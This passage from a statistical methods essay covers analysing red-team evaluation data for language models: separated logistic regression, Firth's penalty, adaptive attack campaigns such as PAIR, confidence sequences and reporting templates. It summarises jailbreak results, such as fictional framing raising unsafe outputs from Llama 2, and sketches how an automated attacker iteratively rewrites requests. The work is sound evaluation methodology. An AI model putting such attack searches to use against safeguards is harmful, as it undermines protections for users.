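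Both simulated options had success rates near 50%, so separation wasn't the cause. When failures are rare, an evaluator can face this problem and separation at once, and a penalty only deals with the infinite estimate that separation produces.

### Treating each campaign as one trial

The simplest remedy is to change the unit of analysis from the single prompt to the whole sequence of prompts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each informed by the last response, has run one trial. Counting the prompts separately would overstate the number of trials a hundredfold. An independent replication starts from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

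PAIR, one of the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, fits this description. A second language model rewrites the request in three parallel streams of up to three rounds each, a judge model scores every round, and the search can stop early. That gives at most nine responses for each of the 50 requests. On Llama 2, the Qwen3 grader marked four campaigns as successful and none of the plain requests. With one row per campaign, Firth's odds ratio is (4.5/46.5)/(0.5/50.5), or 9.8.

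This number comes from comparing a whole search with a single plain request, so it includes the benefit of extra tries. Evaluators can't remove that benefit with the formula $1-(1-p)^K$, which gives the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts, because it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues note that adaptive attacks may not meet those conditions. Results also depend on the attack settings. On Vicuna, an attack based on repeated rewriting beat the fictional framing by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points when both attacks were limited to five responses per request and the rewriting attack had one search stream instead of five.

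PAIR also uses the same model, Qwen3, to steer the search and grade the result. The search therefore favours responses that Qwen3 accepts, including any it accepts by mistake. Treating each campaign as one trial doesn't correct this.

The features have to describe the whole campaign, as the target model, system prompt and starting strategy do, and the evaluators should set them before it begins. Features that develop during a campaign can mislead. If every campaign stops at its first success or after 20 prompts, then every campaign shorter than 20 prompts succeeded, and the stopping rule alone makes campaign length separate the data. A tactic that attackers try only after several refusals will look ineffective, because it appears mostly in campaigns that were going badly.

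Campaigns are expensive, and running only a few gives an imprecise estimate of a small success rate. If five independent campaigns of the same kind all fail, the exact 95% upper bound on their success rate is 45%. If 20 all fail, the bound is 14%.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe one. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a single failure is nine times as probable if the model is acceptable. With ordinary prompts that produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% from an acceptable one, evaluators would need about 4,400 safe outputs for equally strong evidence. But if the campaign succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, even five failures are weaker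 evidence than the single failure in the first case. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. The rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate because they need a model they already know to be acceptable.

### Rerunning frozen prompts

Another option is to let attackers search freely, then test the prompts they found in a new experiment. The evaluators fix the prompts and the number of runs for each, then send them in fresh conversations without changing anything in response to the results. Because the new trials have a fixed sample size, the theory behind Firth's correction applies again, as do the usual methods for repeated requests. To estimate a feature's effect, the evaluators also need a matching version of each prompt without that feature.

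The original success must not count in the new data. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of success and the attacker tries each once, about ten will succeed. The log will show a 100% success rate for those ten, but in reruns their rate will be about 1%. In the abandonment example, leaving out the first trial of each surviving feature has the same benefit, because the other nine trials have an average success rate of 20%. The abandoned features then have no data, which describes what the attacker learned about them more fairly than an estimate of 0% or 25%.

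Nie and colleagues examine drawing two samples after each choice, one to guide later choices and one to estimate the rate. The held-out samples give unbiased estimates but use half the budget, and their mean squared error was 101% to 135% of the original estimate's. Using a likelihood that conditions on the sequence of choices reduced the error to 40% to 99% of the original and removed most of the bias. This method requires random noise in the choices and full knowledge of the selection rule, so it suits an automated attacker but not a human one.

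Replaying frozen prompts measures how often known attacks work but, unlike the original campaign, not how easily someone could find them. Multi-turn attacks are also hard to replay, because the model may answer the second message differently and the attacker's third message may then no longer make sense. Evaluators can instead freeze the entire conversation up to the final prompt, but the results then apply only to that conversation.

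### Recording randomised choices

An automated attacker can favour promising prompts without ruining the analysis if it makes each choice at random and logs the probabilities. Zhang, Janson and Murphy weight each trial by

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\pi^*(x_t)}{\pi_t(x_t)}},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability with which the attacker chose that prompt and $\pi^*$ is a reference probability set in advance. With two options and an even reference, a trial chosen with probability 0.05 gets a weight of 3.2 and one chosen with probability 0.95 gets 0.73. The weights stop the variance from depending on the campaign's early luck. In the simulations, the weighted regressions had reliable coverage.

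The guarantee requires every relevant choice to keep a probability above some minimum, so the attacker can never completely abandon an option. The regression model must also be correct, and its coefficients must lie within a bounded range, which rules out a hard block. The outcome may depend on the history only through the current prompt. Zhang, Janson and Murphy explain that their derivation fails when actions change the state of the system, as they do in a conversation.

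When the model is wrong, the quantity being estimated depends on the attacker's choices. Suppose role play raises the failure rate from 10% to 40% on one topic but leaves it at 10% on another. In a regression that ignores topic, the odds ratio for role play is 3.0 if the attacker uses it equally on both topics, and 5.3 if 90% of its use is on the first. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2025) therefore defines the target by a fixed mix of choices and uses the full ratio of probabilities as the weight, not its square root. In tests based on data from osteoarthritis patients, this method controlled false positives, while earlier methods had poor coverage when the model was wrong.

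Weighting the trials does not remove separation. A positive weight changes how much a trial counts but not which side of the dividing line it is on, so a weighted maximum likelihood estimate is infinite whenever the unweighted one is. An analyst could add Firth's penalty to the weighted likelihood, but neither paper's guarantees cover that combination.

When a human red-teamer chooses prompts by hunch, there are no selection probabilities to log. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) builds its intervals for average effects from logged probabilities. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) also requires known probabilities, and lists as an open question when estimated ones would be good enough.

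*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a design for estimating failure rates that limits the weights. The software draws a test from the target mix with probability $1-\alpha$, and from a distribution that concentrates on suspected failures with probability $\alpha$. The weight is the test's probability under the target mix divided by its overall probability of selection, and it can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose the target mix gives ten features equal shares, $\alpha = 1/2$, and the adaptive part always picks the feature it currently favours. That feature has a 55% chance of selection and a weight of 0.18, while each of the others has a 5% chance and a weight of 2. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the target mix.

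Asiaee tested this design on methods for interpreting neural networks, but a red team could also use it. If a person makes the adaptive choices, the probabilities of those choices remain unknown. The half that the software drew at random is still a fair sample on its own, provided each trial starts a new conversation.

### Modelling the number of attempts

If campaigns stop at the first success, analysts can model how many attempts they needed. Each campaign contributes one row per attempt until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The regression then estimates the chance of success on attempt $k$, given that all earlier attempts failed:

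$$\log\frac{h_k}{1-h_k} = a_k + x^\top\beta.$$

The terms $a_k$ let this chance change as the campaign goes on. Campaigns that exhaust their budget stay in the data, and the analyst doesn't have to count them as successes on the last attempt.

This describes the data better than a regression that treats all attempts alike, but the trend in $a_k$ is easy to misread. In the earlier mix of requests, where attacks have a 50% success rate on half the requests and 1% on the other half, 25.5% of first attempts succeed. Among requests that reach the fifth attempt the rate is 4.0%, and by the tenth it is 1.1%. The rate falls because the easy requests leave the data first, not because requests became harder or attackers got worse. A random intercept for each request can account for this, but a dataset with one success per request contains little information about how much the requests differ.

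The stopping bias also remains. The likelihood is the same as for a logistic regression on individual attempts, and ordinary Firth software still treats the number of rows as fixed. This error is small if a coefficient depends on dozens of successes and large if it depends on one or two. A feature that never succeeds still has an infinite maximum likelihood estimate, because every campaign that used it ran out of budget.

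### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Evaluators can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any point. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) constructs these sequences for logistic regression and other models, and allows the attacker to choose each prompt based on past outcomes.

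1. Before each trial, forecast the probability of an unsafe output using only earlier trials.
2. After the trial, divide the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome by the probability under a candidate set of coefficients.
3. Multiply these ratios over all trials so far.
4. Reject the candidate if the product reaches 20.

Under the true coefficients, the product's expected value stays at 1 from one trial to the next, however the attacker chooses the prompts. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This guarantee holds even if the forecasts are bad, though better forecasts give narrower intervals.

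Firth's estimate is useful here for forecasting each trial in a single group from the group's earlier trials, using $(S+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. After 50 safe outputs, the confidence sequence built from these forecasts has an upper bound of 10.5% on the failure rate, compared with 5.8% if the evaluators had planned exactly 50 trials. After 300 safe outputs, the bound is 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for a planned 300. Chang recommends declaring a rate practically zero only when the whole confidence sequence lies below a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 5%, that takes 116 safe outputs in a row, compared with 59 in a planned experiment. Firth's estimate itself falls to 5% after nine.

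The same method works on separated data because it doesn't need a finite maximum likelihood estimate. With these forecasts for both groups, the 95% confidence sequence for the Llama 2 odds ratio runs from about 1.85 to infinity after the 100 trials. The penalised profile interval has a much higher lower limit, 5.6. Nguyen and colleagues fixed their 50 requests in advance, so they don't need the confidence sequence's extra protection. If they had watched the results and stopped when the difference looked convincing, 1.85 would be the safer lower limit to report.

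Confidence sequences can also be too wide to be useful. Asiaee's simplest version has a margin of 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 trials drawn from the target mix, and 19 points if half of the sampling is adaptive. Both margins are too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adjusts to the observed variance reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

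Adaptive sampling doesn't necessarily narrow the intervals faster, either. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compared ways to choose benchmark questions when estimating a model's overall accuracy. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules, partly because a rule that concentrates on a few questions gives the others very small probabilities and therefore very large weights. A plain random sample may be the best way to measure how common a failure is, even if an adaptive attacker is the best way to find it.

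## What should an evaluation report print when its data are separated?

Recent studies have dealt with separation in different ways. *Please Reach Out* kept the features that could separate its data and used Firth's method. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani et al., 2026) removed the separating feature so that an ordinary regression would converge. Two red-team studies fitted mixed models, one with weak priors and the other with no penalty.

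### Keeping the feature and adding a penalty

The study of chatbot referrals tested whether models send users to professional help more often as symptoms get worse. The researchers took 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety from two clinical questionnaires. For each symptom they wrote prompts at four levels of severity, from no symptom to severe, with five paraphrases per level. They sent the 840 prompts to eight models, and a language model judged whether each response referred the user to a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline.

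They ran a separate regression for each combination of model and referral type, with an intercept, 41 coefficients for symptoms and three for severity. Each severity coefficient compares one level with the level below it. They used penalised likelihood-ratio tests and 95% profile intervals, and corrected the p-values for testing eight models.

Every model made significantly more referrals for a mild symptom than for none, but further increases in severity didn't always raise the rate. Four models rarely mentioned helplines, and severity rarely made a significant difference to how often they did. The lack of significance is weak evidence that those models ignore severity, because a regression with so few referrals has little power. Readers can see how rare the referrals are because the researchers plot the observed rates as well as the odds ratios. Firth's fitted rates could be up to 2.7 percentage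 points too high for such rare referrals, but the observed rates don't have this error.

A zero in these data could also result from the judge's error. On 336 responses that a person had also labelled, the judge missed about a fifth of the helplines. If a model gave only one helpline across a group of prompts, there would be roughly a 21% chance that the data showed none.

*Please Reach Out* is less consistent about the unit of analysis. Its follow-up experiments combined each of the 840 disclosures with five or ten contexts, such as an instruction to play a fictional character, which cut referrals by more than half for most models. Each regression then had 4,200 or 8,400 rows, and more of the odds ratios were significant. The researchers attribute this to greater precision, but Firth's method treats the rows as independent even though many contain the same disclosure. When they tested the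 average effect of each context, they more cautiously used one average per symptom, which gave 42 observations instead of thousands.

### Removing the feature

Ramineni and colleagues used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, to look for patterns in models' written reasoning that predict stereotyped answers. A language model labelled each piece of reasoning for behaviours such as overthinking, unsupported assumptions about a group, and acknowledging possible bias. Of the 125,487 answers in the regression, about 900 (0.72%) were wrong in a way that matched a stereotype.

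In part of the data, the label for acknowledging bias predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and the ordinary fit didn't converge stably. The researchers tried an L1 penalty, which made the coefficients stable but gave no valid p-values. They then removed the label and used the reduced model as their main one, because it converged and its p-values were interpretable. To defend this choice, they showed that the other coefficients barely changed. The coefficient for overthinking, their strongest predictor, was about 2.06 in all three fits.

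That check is reassuring about overthinking, but it provides no information about the missing label. Ramineni and colleagues introduced that label partly to find out whether a model that notices its own possible bias goes on to avoid it. They later used the regression's findings to write a prompt for detecting biased reasoning, and the prompt also omits this behaviour while listing the other five. Rusch and colleagues include removing a variable to "fix" the fit among the mistakes that undiagnosed separation can lead to.

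Firth's method would have both converged and given a p-value. With about 31 coefficients and 900 biased answers, it would have made the average fitted rate too high by only 2% or less in relative terms. Its estimate can have the wrong sign for a rarely used feature, but at a base rate of 0.72% this is mainly a risk for combinations of labels with fewer than about 70 answers.

The labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators on this label (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), so labelling errors may have contributed to the separation. Another problem is that the standard errors treat all the answers as independent, although each of the 31,372 questions appears about four times, once for each combination of two models and two prompts.

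### Mixed models in two red-team studies

Van Doren and Ford used a mixed model to predict whether an attack succeeded. The model had random intercepts for annotators and prompts, and they did not report using a penalty. For prompts with images, their coefficient for Pixtral 12B compared with GPT-4o is 4.67 in the table of results and 4.27 in the text, which correspond to odds ratios of 107 and 72. The confidence interval and the pairwise comparisons agree with 4.67, so 4.27 is probably an error.

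These attacks succeeded 61% of the time on Pixtral and 8% on GPT-4o, and these raw rates give an odds ratio of about 18, much smaller than 107. Both figures can be right, because 107 is the odds ratio for the same prompt and annotator, while 18 comes from pooling easy and hard prompts. But a reader who sees only 107 could overestimate the gap in failure rates. Printing the rates next to the coefficient prevents this and makes mistakes easier to spot.

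Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, repeated the experiment on newer models in English and Mexican Spanish. They fitted Bayesian mixed models whose coefficients had normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. They describe the prior probability of log-odds effects beyond ±4 as negligible, but it is about 4.6%, and the earlier study estimated an effect of 4.67.

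The prior hardly matters for their main comparisons, because even the safest model had a success rate of about 11% and there were 52,272 ratings. It would matter a great deal on a table as small as the Llama 2 example, where it gives an odds ratio of about 24 with a flat intercept, compared with Firth's 44.

The unit of analysis is a bigger problem. The 52,272 ratings describe only 5,808 responses, because nine annotators rated each one. The regressions have random intercepts for scenarios and annotators but not for responses, so they treat nine ratings of one obviously harmful response as nearly independent. If two ratings of the same response still had a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for the scenario and the annotators, nine ratings would carry only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow, and a random intercept for each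 response would help.

The graders also differed by language, since English speakers rated the English responses and Spanish speakers rated the Spanish ones. Ford and colleagues point out that Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, which a uniformly more lenient panel couldn't explain. This is a good argument about the ranking, but the size of each language effect could still depend on which nine people were on each panel.

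### A procedure for separated data

The evaluators should choose the features, their coding and the penalty before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they could pick whichever finite estimate suits them.

1. Test for separation. Run the linear program on the exact regression that the report will use, including any interactions, and record which coefficients are infinite and in which direction. Rusch and colleagues recommend this test as a routine part of every analysis of categorical outcomes.
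2. Find the cause. Read the responses that decide whether the data are separated, score them with a second grader, and ask the developer whether a filter could have blocked the prompts.
3. Choose the unit of analysis. This is whatever someone would draw afresh if they repeated the study, such as requests, templates, models or whole campaigns. If the rows change, test for separation again. A feature with both safe and unsafe outputs may have only successes once each row is a campaign.
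4. Fit the model with the separating feature still in it. First multiply the number of trials with each feature by the failure rate in the other trials. If the result is below one half, Firth's estimate can have the wrong sign and a log-F(1,1) prior is safer. Otherwise, use Firth's method with profile intervals.
5. Compare penalties. Refit with weights of 0.1 and 1 on the log-determinant instead of ½, or with a different prior. A result that stays about the same comes mostly from the data.
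6. State the claim. Begin with the counts and the limit that barely changed, and name the grader, the sampling settings and the stopping rule.

Here is what this leads to in some of the situations from earlier examples.

| Data | Estimator | Interval | What the report can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs in both groups (Vicuna, 16 of 50 against 12 of 50) | Firth or maximum likelihood | Profile | "The odds ratio is about 1.5, and the data are compatible with values from 0.6 to 3.6." |
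| None in one group, different requests in each (15 of 50 against 0 of 50) | Firth | Lower limit of the penalised profile interval | "The odds ratio is at least 5.6." |
| None in one group, same requests in both (Llama 2) | Firth on the pairs | Lower limit, penalised profile or exact | "For the same request, the odds ratio is at least 4.2." |
| A rarely used feature (0 of 10 against 100 of 100,000) | Log-F(1,1) | Profile | "Ten trials are too few to show whether the feature raises or lowers the odds." |
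| None in either group (0 of 50 in each) | None | Exact upper bound for each rate | "Each rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence, and the data can't rank them." |
| A confirmed filter blocks every prompt with the feature | Regression on the other prompts | Profile | "The filter blocked every prompt with the feature. The odds ratios describe the rest." |
| Many versions of a few scenarios (no harm in 108 scenarios) | None for that model | Exact upper bound, one observation per scenario | "In similar scenarios, the model would do harm in at most 2.7%." |
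| An adaptive search (4 successes for 50 requests) | Success rate per search | Exact | "The search succeeded on 4 of 50 requests, with up to nine responses each, which is compatible with rates from 2% to 19%." |

If the group with the feature is the one without unsafe outputs, the report should print "at most" instead of "at least". The claim about new scenarios assumes that the tested scenarios are representative. The exact interval is valid for the adaptive search because the evaluators fixed the number of searches in advance. Otherwise, they would need a confidence sequence.

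### A specimen paragraph

The Llama 2 data contain the same 50 requests with and without the fictional framing, so the paragraph below uses the matched-pairs estimate of 31 instead of the unpaired 44.

> Llama 2-7B produced unsafe outputs for 0 of 50 plain requests and for 15 of the same 50 requests with a fictional framing, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 44). In all 15 pairs with different outcomes, the framed version was the unsafe one, so the data are separated and the maximum likelihood odds ratio is infinite. For the same request, the framing multiplied the odds of an unsafe output by at least 4.2, the lower end of the 95% penalised profile interval. An exact method gives a lower limit of 3.6. Firth's estimate is 31, but it depends heavily on the penalty. With weights of 0.1 and 1 instead of ½, the estimates are 151 and 16, and the lower limits are 6.0 and 3.3.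 The upper limit of about 4,000 comes entirely from the penalty. The language model Qwen3-30B graded the responses. On the framed requests, a keyword filter counted 24 unsafe outputs and a fine-tuned classifier counted none. All three graders counted none on the plain requests. The evaluators fixed the requests in advance and sampled one response to each version at a temperature of 0.8. The plain rate could be as high as 5.8% (one-sided 95% bound). When the evaluators sampled 100 responses to each plain request, half of the requests produced at least one output that Qwen3 marked as unsafe. These results apply to one fictional template.

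With default settings, R's glm function summarises the same comparison as an odds ratio of 135 million with a p-value of 0.99. The specimen is much longer, and a report with many features could move most of the details to a table or an appendix. The counts, the lower limit and the disagreement between graders should stay in the main text, because readers can't check anything else without the counts, and the choice of grader could remove the effect.

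If an abstract has room for only one sentence, it could report that a fictional framing raised the number of unsafe outputs from 0 to 15 in 50 matched requests according to one grader, and that two other graders counted 24 and 0 for the framed requests. Giving only the odds ratio of 31 would leave out the most important uncertainty, the disagreement between graders, and imply a precision that the data don't have.

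### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur has proposed a template of 22 fields for evaluations that find no harmful outputs, with one form for each model and kind of harm. The simplest fields, which are also the most useful, record the unit that counts as a trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs in that unit, and the number of responses per prompt.

Developers rarely publish even this much. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures described how strongly the trials depended on one another.

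Exact counts can still be ambiguous if their units differ. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but the developers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, and notes that the card doesn't contain enough information to calculate the rate per response. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the observed rate per response, which is the rate users would care about, could have been anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%).

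Kaur also asks evaluators to state which claim their sample can support. Suppose they want to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5%. A run of 138 safe outputs is twice as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one, and a run of 458 is ten times as probable. The 50 plain requests in the running example are too few to reach either ratio and support only an upper bound on the harm rate.

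The template is less practical than it looks. Kaur describes completing it as mostly reporting what a laboratory already has, which is true of the counts but not of every field. The fields include the correlation within clusters, which evaluators can't estimate from a run with no harmful outputs, and the rate at which the same procedure elicits harm from an acceptable model, which is also hard to estimate. Developers who don't publish a numerator seem unlikely to complete all 22 fields, and a short form that everyone filled in would probably be more useful.

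The template also lacks important fields for the grader's identity, the grader's error rates and the stopping rule. It covers a single harm rate, not the effects of prompt features. To report a separated regression, evaluators would need to add the counts for each feature, the infinite coefficients, the baseline and coding, the penalty, and the results with at least one other penalty.

### Software in R and Python

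Programs that offer "logistic regression" don't all compute the same thing. The Llama 2 table is a convenient test because it has only two groups, which makes the answers easy to calculate. The last column shows the framing coefficient each program's method should give if we ignore the pairing.

| Software | What it computes | Framing coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| logistf (R) | Firth's method with penalised profile intervals by default, and the FLIC and FLAC corrections | 3.79, interval 1.72 to 8.65 |
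| brglm2 (R) | Firth's bias reduction or median bias reduction, with Wald tests in the standard summary | 3.79 or about 4.8 |
| brms (R) | Bayesian regression, including mixed models, with priors that the analyst can set | Depends on the priors |
| fisher.test (R) | Exact conditional test and interval for two groups | Infinite, interval 1.5 to infinity |
| firthlogist (Python) | Firth's method with penalised profile intervals | 3.79, interval 1.72 to 8.65 |
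| statsmodels, Logit (Python) | Maximum likelihood | Infinite, so any finite value is an artefact |
| scikit-learn, LogisticRegression (Python) | Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ by default, without standard errors | 2.08 |

The scikit-learn result is the easiest to misread. Its odds ratio of 8.0 looks ordinary, but the size comes from a default penalty designed for prediction, and without that penalty the estimate is infinite. In statsmodels, the built-in check for perfect separation tests whether the model predicts every outcome correctly. The Llama 2 data don't meet that condition, because the framed requests produced both safe and unsafe outputs.

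In R, the packages detectseparation and divoRce test for separation before fitting. Python users can run the same linear program with SciPy's linprog, and SciPy can also compute the exact conditional interval for two groups. To compare penalties in logistf, the analyst can change tau, the weight on the log-determinant (½ by default).

A report should name the package, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults, because defaults can change between versions, as the variance formula in logistf did. Running the two-group table through the software before analysing real data is also a useful check, since a program that doesn't return 3.79 isn't using Firth's standard penalty.
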